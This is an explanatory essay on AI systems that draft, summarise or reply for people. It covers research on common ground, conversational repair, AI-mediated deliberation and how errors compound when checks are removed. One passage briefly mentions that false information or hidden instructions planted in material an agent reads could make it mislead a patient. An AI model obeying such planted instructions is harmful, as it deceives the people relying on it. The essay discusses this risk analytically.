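# AI agents that write, summarise and answer for people: effects on mutual understanding and control

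## What AI intermediaries do, and how people come to understand each other

An AI intermediary is an AI system that people communicate through. It may write messages for someone to send, summarise messages they would otherwise have read in full, or answer in their name. Automatic spelling correction was an early, modest example. Current systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. These systems can write a whole letter, reduce a week of email to a paragraph or arrange a meeting with little help.

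Researchers call communication through such systems AI-mediated communication. In 2020, Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve a communicative or personal goal. An agent here is any software that takes in information and acts to get the best expected result, however it reasons, so the definition covers both spelling correctors and programs that write entire messages. Hancock, Naaman and Levy compare such systems mainly by how much they change, in which medium, toward what goal (such as seeming trustworthy or funny), how far they work without the sender's supervision, and whether they serve the sender or the receiver.

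They also excluded conversations with Siri or Alexa, because those assistants represent nobody else, and news feeds and email filters, because a definition that took in every algorithm between two people would be too wide to guide research. A program that summarises a manager's inbox is harder to classify. It resembles a filter because it determines what he sees, but it also replaces the sender's wording with its own, whereas a filter in 2020 only moved messages around. That difference seems reason enough to include it in the definition.

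### One message, three roles

Suppose an engineer writes to her manager that a product launch is "likely in March", but that a supplier may be late and a colleague disagrees. Her message contains a forecast, a reason for doubt and a record of dissent. AI can be involved at several points between her writing it and him reading it, and the easiest way to tell these roles apart is to ask who approves what.

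A *drafter* writes or rewrites a message that a person then sends. The engineer types a few notes and the drafter turns them into an email. She can read the email before she approves it, though she may not read it closely.

A *summariser* selects and condenses messages before a person reads them. The manager opens his morning digest and finds one line about the launch among thirty other items. The engineer approved her email but never saw that line. The manager chose to use a summariser, but he cannot tell from the digest what it left out, so nobody has approved the summary as a fair account of the engineer's email.

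A *delegate* is software that answers, asks or negotiates for a person, the principal, who approves a task or a rule in advance but not each message. The manager's delegate might write back to ask for a firm date. The engineer's delegate might answer a question about the supplier while she is asleep. The counterparty, the person or agent on the other side, may not know which sentences the principal has seen.

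In current products, a setting often determines whether the AI is a drafter or a delegate. In August 2026 OpenAI let ChatGPT's Mac app read and send a user's text messages. According to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT can now read and send your Apple Messages on Mac*, the app by default shows the message and its recipients and waits for approval. A user who picks "Always allow sending to this chat" skips that step, and OpenAI warns that this removes the final review. Its guide also lists a known fault that tasks with full access may not show the confirmation at all. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the agents that a company's staff build for a team need human approval by default for any action that changes something, but whoever builds the agent can alter that. The same software can therefore switch from drafter to delegate, and the recipient would have no obvious way to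 notice.

### How something becomes shared

Whether any of this harms or helps understanding depends on what understanding between people consists of. The influential *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) explains it through *common ground*, which is what the parties to a conversation know, believe and assume together, and take each other to share. Clark and Brennan argue that saying something is not enough to add it to the common ground. A speaker's contribution is complete only when the listener has given evidence of having understood it.

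Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a recorded conversation. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. "Have a car?" she replies. "Yeah," he answers, and she tells him no. Alan's first turn was a complete question, but on their account he had not yet succeeded in asking her anything, because she had not understood him. A listener may fail to notice that anyone spoke, notice without hearing the words, hear the words without understanding what the speaker meant, or understand it. The speaker cannot see which of these has happened and has to rely on signs. An email read receipt is a poor sign of understanding, because it shows only that someone opened the message.

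Clark and Brennan hold that people ordinarily look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming so unless somebody objects. This evidence is mainly acknowledgements ("uh huh", a nod), continued attention, and a next turn that makes sense as a response. People need to understand each other only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". "Likely in March" is enough if the manager only wants to know whether to keep some days free in spring, but if he is about to sign a contract with a penalty for late delivery, he needs to know how likely, and what it depends on.

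Now suppose the manager writes back, "Then I'll hold the press date until the supplier confirms." The engineer has excellent evidence that he understood, because nobody who had missed the point about the supplier would have written that. If his delegate produces the same sentence, she has evidence that the software handled her words sensibly, but very little about what her manager believes. Clark and Brennan were writing about people, so this is an inference from their account, though a small one.

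Clark and Brennan also argue that people in conversation minimise the *joint* work of reaching acceptance. Blurting out a rough version and letting the listener help often takes less total effort than crafting a perfect sentence alone. A drafter lets the sender produce a polished sentence with almost no effort, but it does not directly help her find out whether the reader took it as she meant it, which is also part of the joint work.

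Classic experiments show common ground building up. In the 1960s, Krauss and colleagues had people describe unfamiliar designs to a partner over the telephone. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) recounts that the partners developed short references to things they had already described, and needed fewer words as they went on. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) gives word and turn counts for one pair in a later experiment of the same kind. The pair took 54 words and six turns to settle on one figure in the first trial, 11 words and two turns in the third, and four words and two turns in the sixth. This is only one pair, but the paper lists several other studies with the same pattern, including those of Krauss and Weinheimer.

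The four words worked because of the fifty that came before, and would probably mean little to a stranger. Colleagues have similar shorthand. After three launches together, a manager may know that a particular engineer's "likely" is more reliable than other people's. An intermediary that sees only the latest email lacks that history. One with access to years of their correspondence might recover some of it, which is one reason the effect of intermediaries on mutual understanding is not settled in advance.

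People are not especially good at judging what knowledge they share. In the experiments that Poelitz and colleagues review, speakers overestimated their partners' knowledge and often held partly wrong beliefs about it. They coped because their partners' reactions corrected these mistakes.

### Repair

Linguists call noticing and correcting a misunderstanding *repair*, and it happens often. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports on recordings of informal conversation in 12 languages, including one sign language, from eight language families. In 48.5 hours of conversation, the researchers found 2,053 moments when a listener signalled trouble, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The next such moment nearly always came within five minutes.

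In every language studied, listeners had the same three basic ways to signal a problem with what they had just heard. They could show that there was a problem without saying where ("Huh?"), ask about a particular part ("Who?"), or offer their own interpretation for confirmation ("She had a boy?"). They tended to use the most specific one they could, which saves the speaker effort. The question and the speaker's clarification together were on average no longer than the utterance that had caused the problem.

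The figure of 1.4 minutes comes from relaxed talk between relatives and friends, often over food or games, and cannot be applied to office email. It also leaves out the corrections that speakers make to their own sentences before anyone asks, so it understates how much repair goes on. It does show that frequent small misunderstandings are normal, and that ordinary conversation works because they are quick to fix.

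Misunderstandings take longer to fix in writing. A reader can reread a text and a writer can revise it before sending, but errors surface later and can spread through several messages first. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) reports that people on the discussion site commonly start repairs but often don't complete them. The paper divides a repair into three parts: the source of the trouble, a signal that something is wrong, and the completion that resolves it. In the engineer's case, the manager's signal might be "likely as in six chances in ten, or nine?" The question takes ten seconds to write, but he will write it only if the word "likely" reaches him and strikes him as vague, and it will help only if someone who knows the answer replies.

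Two older findings suggest that AI could disturb this habit on both the human and the AI side. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less willing to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. They also cite work by Shaikh and colleagues, from 2024 and 2025, which found that people and language models differ in how often they seek clarification. Neither finding is about the agents on sale in late 2026, which may well ask for clarification more often.

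### Knowing that the other knows

Two people can know the same thing and still be unable to act on it together. Suppose the engineer knows that the supplier may deliver late, and the manager has read this in his digest, but she doesn't know whether the digest mentioned it. When he announces a March launch to customers, she can't tell whether he has accepted the risk, in which case she should get on with her work, or never heard of it and needs a call at once.

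They lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge between two people when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Clark and Brennan, who write of "mutual belief", address the objection that this series never ends. If every "uh huh" needed its own "uh huh" in reply, no conversation could end. They answer that some evidence of understanding needs no separate acknowledgement. A fitting next turn both shows understanding of the previous one and moves the conversation along. So in practice people get close enough to common knowledge through ordinary exchange, provided each sees the other's reactions.

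The problem grows in larger groups. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) imagines an agency of 40 people whose software vendor emails the office manager that a contract will renew on November 1 instead of December 1. The office manager's AI agent flags the email. The operations lead, who planned to cancel some licences before December, doesn't hear about the change because their agent reads different mail. The case is invented, and Reynar's company sells a product meant to close this gap, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen. But it shows how everyone can have an agent that does its job while the group as a whole remains uninformed. A careless office manager could cause the same problem without AI.

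### Epistemic autonomy

The last concept, *epistemic autonomy*, is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs and value judgements by their own reasoning. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh uses a related term, epistemic agency, for people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. In *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025), he argues that AI can weaken that control even when it gives people more information.

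Coeckelbergh's main example is Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and later learns that her beliefs have no scientific support. She is free to change her mind, but her surroundings can make this harder. A propagandist may use AI to target her, she may live among sources that all agree with her, and AI may show her correlations (between skin colour and success, for instance) that she mistakes for causes. Only the targeting has to be deliberate. He compares these influences to a supermarket that changes what people buy by moving the shelves.

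This is a thought experiment, mostly about social media, so it shows how the loss could occur but not how often it does. But its distinction between autonomy and being well informed also applies to office mail. Suppose two managers both believe, correctly, that the launch will probably come in March. One has read the engineer's reasons and weighed the colleague's objection, while the other has accepted a line in a digest. They are equally well informed about the date. A week later, the supplier reports a delay. The first manager knows at once that the forecast is in trouble. The second does not know that the forecast depended on the supplier, and has to wait for the next digest. Someone can also reason with full independence but end up wrong because the information they started from was bad.

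People can be autonomous in this sense without working everything out alone. Coeckelbergh stresses that beliefs belong to a community of knowledge, and philosophers still dispute how far people choose what they believe. Managers relied on assistants and briefing notes long before AI. The harder question is whether people who rely on a summary can still find out the reasons behind it, and whether they do so when it matters.

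### How common the roles are in late 2026

Drafting tools have been around longest. Hancock and colleagues noted that by 2020 the suggested replies and sentence completions in Google's Gmail had already brought AI into millions of conversations. Newer tools write the whole email and send it on command. In June 2026 the reviewer in TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* checked ChatGPT's proposed text, clicked "Allow" and saw the email arrive seconds later, though without its attachment.

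Personal agents that monitor an inbox are now available too. OpenAI launched "dots" on September 29, 2026. Each dot runs on a separate computer in the cloud, where it can browse the web and use any of some 4,000 apps that its owner connects. Its owner can also reach it through the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). At first a personal account needed a plan that starts at $100 a month. On December 2 OpenAI extended dots to its $20 plan worldwide, while Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free where it is available (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The same expansion included the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). For large organisations the default may matter more than the price. Eligible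 enterprise customers have had dots since November 18 unless an administrator opts out (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*).

Dots are only partly delegates so far. Users choose what a dot may do on its own, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email or a message among the actions that may need additional review. Keverenge reports that dots will soon get their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one into a scheduling thread and leave it to find a time that suits everybody. OpenAI is also working on dots that take notes in a meeting, answer their owner's questions privately and start on follow-up tasks before the meeting ends. Organisations can already buy delegates through Presence, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in July. Its agents answer questions from customers or staff, take approved actions and pass difficult cases on.

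All this shows what people can use, but not how many let an agent condense their mail or reply in their name. A default setting in a company's software is weak evidence of that. Individual accounts give some idea of how people divide these tasks with agents in practice. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler describes getting a morning summary of his inbox from each of three agents, Muse, dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet. At first he still checked the inbox himself, but after a few months he became comfortable leaving that to the agents. Yet he turns down every reply they draft, because he wants to know what goes out under his name. Siegler is one enthusiast who tests such products for a living, but he is strikingly more willing to let agents read for him than write for him.

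### Three views of where this leads

The hopeful view is that AI intermediaries help people understand each other by making messages clearer, finding what matters when there are too many to read, and conveying meaning between people with different languages and skills. A second view is that understanding and control weaken as people hand over many small tasks for convenience. This would be part of what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society step by step as AI takes over roles that needed them. Others expect sudden failures, such as a leak or a false instruction that somebody acts on, or public resistance to the technology, to matter more than any gradual loss.

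## The view that AI intermediaries help people understand each other

People who take the hopeful view point out that communication often fails even when no AI is involved. Friends chatting over dinner have to clear up a misunderstanding every minute or two, and speakers tend to overestimate what their listeners know. Caring about the other person doesn't prevent these failures. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to comfort a chatbot that played someone in trouble. Those who described themselves as empathetic were no better than others at expressing empathy.

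Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, note further problems with group discussion: it is slow, some people get more of a hearing than others, and some exaggerate their views to gain influence. An AI intermediary can read every contribution and word the same point differently for each reader, and it has no personal ties to the participants.

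*Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which two people never exchange messages directly. Alice chats with an agent that plays Bob, Bob chats with an agent that plays Alice, and the agents pass on what they learn. If Alice mentions that she went to the cinema, the agent playing Alice may tell Bob later, in its own words, when it suits their conversation. Aoyama and colleagues chose not to have messages passed on exactly, because they think agents can sometimes serve the purpose of a conversation better by changing what people say. Such agents could translate between languages, put a teenager's slang into words that an 80-year-old would use, or pass on the reasons in a political argument without the outbursts.

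Leaving out the outbursts might keep two people talking, but if Alice is furious, Bob probably needs to know. The design also interferes with the signs people use to check that they have been understood. When Alice says she went hiking, the agent playing Bob may answer "That sounds refreshing!" before Bob has heard about it. On Clark and Brennan's account of conversation, speakers normally take such a reply as a sign that the listener has understood. Aoyama and colleagues built a prototype, but they leave it to future studies to test whether it helps people understand each other better.

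### How the Habermas Machine finds agreement

The best-known experiment used a less radical design. Tessler, Bakker and their colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

About five people each privately write a short opinion, 65 words on average, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then writes many candidate group statements that combine the opinions in different ways. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements. The system counts these predicted rankings as ballots in a ranked-choice election, under a rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

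The participants now vote for the first time, by ranking a few of the leading candidate statements. Each person then privately writes a critique of the winner. The system runs the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner through the same process to produce revised statements. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the top-ranked revision. One question takes about 15 minutes. The participants know that an algorithm writes the statements, and they never talk to each other.

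To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator. These mediators received training and were promised a bonus for popular statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after critiques. The lack of revision matters because, in three larger samples, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They also ranked revisions higher when the machine had been given their critiques than when it had not, so extra effort alone does not explain their preference.

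Opinions within groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. So mediation seems to have an effect beyond that of reading other people's opinions.

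The mediator may not have to be an AI. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The AI's more certain advantage is speed, as it takes seconds while people take minutes. It might also handle hundreds of opinions at once, though the experiments tested only small groups.

Such a system might simply side with the majority. To check this, the researchers estimated where each text lay between agreeing and disagreeing, and worked out how much the minority's opinions counted in the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

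### Agreeing on a statement and understanding each other

Suppose the engineer's launch team uses a mediator like this, and all five members endorse the statement "We support a March launch if the supplier confirms in time." The engineer endorses it because she expects the supplier to be late, and her manager endorses it because he is sure the supplier will be on time. They have agreed on the statement without discovering that they disagree about the supplier. Tessler and colleagues measured how much people endorsed the statements, how good they thought the statements were and how their positions changed, and none of these measures would reveal such a disagreement. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but saw no clear difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's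 view.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a good group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement", which gives them shared information for their next decision. This is a good answer when the statement sets out the disagreement. A better statement for the launch team would say that members disagree about whether the supplier will deliver.

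Critics doubt that a mediator should aim for endorsement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason with each other, and that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls for AI that strengthens the human and relational side of deliberation.

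The machine's builders concede part of this. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), they write that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, though they may speak more frankly when nobody is there to judge them. They call it an open question whether an agreement lasts without that trust, and warn that a mediator for very large groups might produce bland statements that everyone can accept. *Habermolt* (2026) raises a different objection, that participants still have to do all the reading and writing, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate in their place. That would save time, but it would also remove the only point at which group members now have to read a statement about what the others think.

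A later experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, did examine understanding, and used AI before the conversation instead of during it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss a controversial policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, or watched an unrelated video. Each group then talked directly by text.

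Groups had better discussions after using the chatbot. About 62% of them scored above the median video group on a standard index of discussion quality, which rewards giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. The language model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions. This is a weakness, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and a sample of human ratings.

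Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot rated their understanding of their opponents' reasons slightly higher than the others did. An effect of that size would put about 57% of them above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. After the discussion, the difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the other groups had learned much the same from talking. Chatbot users still reported slightly more empathy than those who had reflected in writing. These measures are also self-reported, and people can be wrong about how well they understand their opponents.

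AI can also join a discussion openly. In two experiments with 4,397 people in total, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that raised missing arguments at set times while four or five people chatted about AI in healthcare. The bot widened the range of arguments even when it was labelled as an AI. Participants could see who had said what, which is harder when an intermediary blends everyone's views into one text.

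### Calming a quarrel

Evidence that AI can calm people down comes mostly from simulations. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Each dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator recruited online, or no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology.

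Negative emotion in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI stepped in. The human mediators made no significant difference. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, perhaps because they were novices. Even so, someone walked away from 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 58% with a human mediator and 54% with none. These differences could easily be due to chance.

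The buyer was always a chatbot, so there was no second person to understand, and the experiment shows only how AI mediation affected the angry person in each exchange. A language model rated the emotions, and its ratings matched those of human readers fairly well for anger but not at all for fear.

Other tests did not involve live disputes. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, had language models judge heated arguments from Reddit and write calming replies, partly with simulated users. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tested whether models can choose the right moment to step into a conflict between people from different cultures. Stepping in at the wrong moment could make a quarrel worse, even if the wording is kind. The models chose the right moment less than a third of the time, though further training improved this.

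### Whose side the assistant is on

A mediator works for everyone in a dispute, but an AI that drafts someone's emails works for that person or their employer. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) tested how much this difference matters in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*. In 80 online sessions, 711 people discussed divisive topics in small groups. After each of four three-minute rounds, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

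An AI drafter suggested messages to some participants as they chatted. One version was given only the user's opinion and instructed to argue for it firmly and not seek compromise. Another was also given the other group members' opinions and instructed to acknowledge their points and look for common ground.

The researchers measured segregation on a scale from -1 to 1, where higher values mean that people mostly share groups with those who agree with them. With the group-minded drafter, segregation fell by 0.135 over the four rounds, significantly more than without AI. The one-sided drafter made no significant difference to segregation, but the groups' average opinions moved further apart than they did without AI. Only about 6% of participants ever changed their stance, so the effects came mainly from who stayed in a group with whom. In a follow-up with new participants, an on-screen reminder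 to acknowledge others and find common ground did not reduce segregation.

This is good evidence that the same technology can bring people together or help separate them, depending on whom it serves. But the contrast is probably larger than it would be in ordinary products. The one-sided drafter was instructed to reinforce the user's stance "even if it is divisive", which few companies would ask for. The drafter that served the whole group had everyone's survey answers, whereas the engineer's drafter has no access to her manager's private views.

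It is also unclear how much more considerate the participants themselves became. With the group-minded drafter, the AI wrote 37% of all messages, and users of both drafters rarely edited the suggestions they accepted. They wrote fewer messages of their own, but those became more positive. Huq and colleagues found that people who stayed in mixed groups kept talking, but did not test whether they understood each other better. They add that mixing is not always good, for instance when it exposes someone to harassment.

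### Coaching people instead of writing for them

AI that helps someone find better words can make them more skilled or simply supply the words each time. Kumar and colleagues tested the first possibility. Each participant had three short text conversations with chatbots that played people with problems such as a lost job or a relative with cancer. Some participants got personal feedback from an AI coach after each conversation. Others watched two brief training videos, got both the feedback and the videos, or got neither.

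Among people who had only the AI coach, 22% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9% of those who watched the videos and 3% of those who had no training. The AI-coached group asked more questions, gave less unwanted advice and more often restated the other person's experience in their own words. Restating it is close to what Clark and Brennan mean by evidence of understanding, because it gives the speaker a chance to correct a misunderstanding.

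The coach taught roughly the behaviours that the researchers' language model then scored, so some improvement on those scores was likely. The result is more convincing because human raters, in a separate test, also tended to find the higher-scoring conversations more empathetic. But nobody in the experiment comforted a real person, and it lasted only one session, so it did not test whether a participant's friend would feel better understood a month later.

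For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people in the summer of 2025 who had asked AI for advice on dealing with others. They were aged 19 to 30, and most were Chinese. With partners, friends and family, they generally wanted help working out what was going on and what to do, but preferred to write the messages themselves. They were more willing to let AI write messages at work.

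Most interviewees said they would take a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort. One woman nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. A few disagreed, and one called it a shortcut in building a relationship. All the interviewees used AI this way themselves, which may have made them judge it more generously, and the study did not include the people they used it to communicate with. Their approval also applies more to advice than to ghostwriting. Wan and Hwang cite a 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people saw less effort in a message when AI had written or changed it.

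Several interviewees believed that AI had helped them understand someone. One had lost all her money to a scam and felt that her parents blamed her. After the AI suggested that they were worried, she explained her feelings to them and the tension eased. A blind man's parents had refused to let him attend his grandfather's funeral, and he thought they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they were worried about his safety and his grief, and this brought him closer to them.

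The AI had never met either family, so its kind interpretation was a guess that may well have been right but could have been wrong. The woman found out more because she then talked to her parents. Some interviewees worried that AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems, and about half saw little or no effect on their relationships. Those who had found it most useful tended to need it less over time, because they had learned to handle similar situations alone. This gives the hopeful view some support, though such learning would be less likely if AI had simply written their messages.

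### Protection against manipulation

An intermediary might also help by siding with someone who is at a disadvantage. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that AI agents could act as a "backstop" against deception by pointing out false claims and misleading rhetoric as people encounter them. Agents could also narrow the gap between experts and everyone else. In a meeting with a doctor, lawyer or broker, an agent could explain the jargon, check the advice for conflicts of interest and suggest questions to ask.

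This would improve understanding, because a patient who does not know what to ask cannot clear up a misunderstanding, and a doctor may take her silence for agreement. However, Marchal and colleagues only propose the idea and do not report an experiment on it. They also describe how it could go wrong. Someone could plant false information or hidden instructions in the material the agent reads, causing it to mislead the patient. The agent might also affirm her existing beliefs, or she might gradually lose the habit of judging advice for herself.

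If an AI agent suggests a question for a patient to ask her doctor, she hears the doctor's reasons and the doctor learns what worries her. If the agent only tells her whether to trust the doctor's advice, she relies on the agent's judgement instead of the doctor's without being able to check either, and the doctor learns nothing about her.

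## The view that AI intermediaries gradually wear away understanding and control

People who expect gradual harm from AI intermediaries often treat two different arguments as one. The first is that people will misunderstand each other more, because intermediaries remove chances to notice mistakes. The second is that people will lose influence over companies, culture and governments, because these will no longer depend on people.

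### Misunderstandings that nobody catches

People have always misunderstood each other, but Abbaschian (2026) argues in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* that they now catch fewer of their misunderstandings. In ordinary conversation, catching them is easy and almost automatic. Each step away from ordinary conversation removes some signs of trouble, such as a puzzled face or a quick "what?". An AI agent adds another link between people, which in Abbaschian's view cannot notice its own misreadings and has no social reason to hesitate.

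Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry about some action. The head of state doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare the action or carry it out, because he thinks this is obvious. The assistant picks the more drastic reading. The ministry's own assistant then treats the letter as an order instead of a query. The minister reads a summary that leaves out the original hedging, and concludes that the matter is urgent. A real ministry would presumably confirm such an order before acting on it, but confirmation is the kind of step that Abbaschian fears will disappear.

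People can also miss such errors without AI. In fog at Tenerife in 1977, a pilot radioed that his aircraft was "now at takeoff". He meant that it had started down the runway, but the controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position. Neither noticed the misunderstanding, and the aircraft hit another on the runway, killing 583 people.

Abbaschian defines a misunderstanding as a gap between what a speaker meant and what a listener took them to mean. The gap matters if it would change what the listener does, commits to or concludes. Disagreement does not count as misunderstanding. For example, the manager might understand the engineer's doubts about the supplier and still announce a March launch.

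### Eleven ways for a message to go wrong

Abbaschian compared accounts of misunderstanding from nine fields, including linguistics, psychology and engineering, and merged those that described the same process. This left eleven mechanisms, which operate at eight points, or layers, in an exchange. Eight of the mechanisms mainly create a gap in meaning, two mainly widen it, and one determines whether anyone detects and repairs it. The examples below apply these mechanisms to the engineer's email.

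| Layer | Mechanism | Main role | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the meaning | Unsettled intention | Generates | The engineer has not decided how likely "likely" is |
| Perspective and common ground | Overestimating what is shared | Generates | She assumes that the manager knows about the supplier's past delays |
| Perspective and common ground | Ignoring the other's viewpoint | Generates | She knows he is new to the project but uses its jargon |
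| Wording | Ambiguity | Generates | "Next Friday" could mean either of two dates |
| Medium | Lost or altered signals | Amplifies | Her email lacks her worried tone of voice |
| Alignment | Different referents | Generates | "The launch" means the product to her and the press event to him |
| Alignment | Unshared assumption | Generates | "Since the supplier stopped replying" is news to him |
| Inference | Missed implication | Generates | He doesn't see that "they have been late before" means "wait" |
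| Inference | Mistaken speech act | Generates | He takes a warning for a complaint |
| Relationship | Misjudged motive or character | Amplifies | He decides that she is being difficult |
| Recovery | Failed repair | Governs detection | Neither checks what the other understood |

The roles can change. A medium usually makes an existing misunderstanding worse, but it creates one if an attachment goes missing.

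Abbaschian also writes communication as a chain of conditional distributions. A conditional distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome, given what came before it. Suppose M is the meaning the engineer intends, X the words she writes, Y the text that reaches the manager and M′ the meaning he reconstructs. In simplified form, the probability of a particular sequence is:

p(M) × p(X | M, S) × p(Y | X) × p(M′ | Y, R)

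The vertical bar means "given". S is what the sender believes about the reader, and R is what the reader already knows and assumes. The full model divides the last factor into four steps, in which the reader works out what the words refer to, what they imply and what attitude lies behind them, then settles on a meaning. Two managers who know different things can read the same words and reasonably reach different conclusions.

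If a summariser drops the words about the supplier, the manager will be wrong even if every later step works perfectly. A fitting reply is strong evidence of understanding because it indicates that every earlier step worked.

In the model, the size of a misunderstanding is separate from how easy it is to notice. People often notice a badly garbled message because the reply to it makes no sense. A small omission can do more harm while the conversation still looks normal. People who rely on fluent summaries have reason to worry about this, because such summaries seldom look garbled.

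On this account, the three kinds of intermediary cause different problems. A summariser leaves out material the reader would need to notice a problem. A drafter words the message using assumptions about the reader that its user never examines. Abbaschian argues that an agent relaying messages between two people removes any chance of correcting a misunderstanding, because neither of them can see where an error came in. That seems too strong for most offices, where the engineer can still ring her manager. But an agent could make fewer mistakes than people while making the remaining ones harder to catch, and a user satisfaction survey would not reveal this.

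### How errors compound

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much checking matters. Suppose the engineer's message passes through four steps: her AI drafter turns her notes into an email, the manager's AI summariser condenses it, the manager reads the summary, and his AI drafter turns his decision into an instruction to the press office. Suppose also that each step introduces a serious error into 5% of the messages that were correct until then.

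If 5% of messages go wrong at each of four steps and nobody catches the errors, about 81.5% of messages get through all four correctly (0.95⁴). If people catch and correct 90% of the errors at each step, the error rate falls to 0.5% per step, and about 98% get through correctly (0.995⁴).

| New errors at each step | Checking | Wrong at the end, per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | People catch 90% at each step | 20 |
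| 5% | None | 185 |
| 2.5% | None | 96 |
| 0.5% | None | 20 |
| 5% | One check at the end catches 90% | 19 |

A system without checks still produces almost five times as many wrong messages as one with checks, even if its error rate is halved. An intermediary would have to make a tenth as many errors to make up for the lost checks. But one good check at the end works about as well as four along the way. If the press office sends the engineer the announcement before publishing it, she can catch errors from every step, including those nobody else could have noticed.

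The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never cancel out. If the same few ambiguous emails caused trouble at every step, the total without checks would be closer to 5% than to 18.5%. Abbaschian analyses only exchanges between two parties and leaves the compounding of errors along a chain to later work. The paper does cite research in which breakdowns between AI agents were one of three main categories of failure.

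The taxonomy is untested. One person applied it to nine cases, only three of which came from documented material, and the evidence behind it is mostly about people. Researchers usually learn of a misunderstanding when somebody corrects it, so undetected misunderstandings, which matter most to this argument, are the hardest to count. There is at least a precedent for technology removing checks that nobody had valued. Abbaschian cites a study of the London Ambulance Service, where a computer system replaced parts of the staff's coordination by radio and telephone, and calls were then lost, delayed or duplicated.

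### Whether people still ask

AI may make people less inclined to ask what a message meant, even when they could. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had 108 adults talk with Cleverbot, a chatbot of the time. Some read its replies on a screen, while others met a person who spoke the replies aloud as they came in. The researchers told only some people in each group that a chatbot was choosing the words.

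They then recorded whether the participant queried each of 3,612 remarks by the chatbot, for instance by asking "What?" or repeating a puzzling word. Knowing that the words came from a chatbot lowered the odds of a query by 41%. If people would otherwise query one remark in five, they would now query about one in eight. Reading from a screen instead of listening to a person lowered the odds by 32%. Both estimates are imprecise, and the effect of the screen could be very small.

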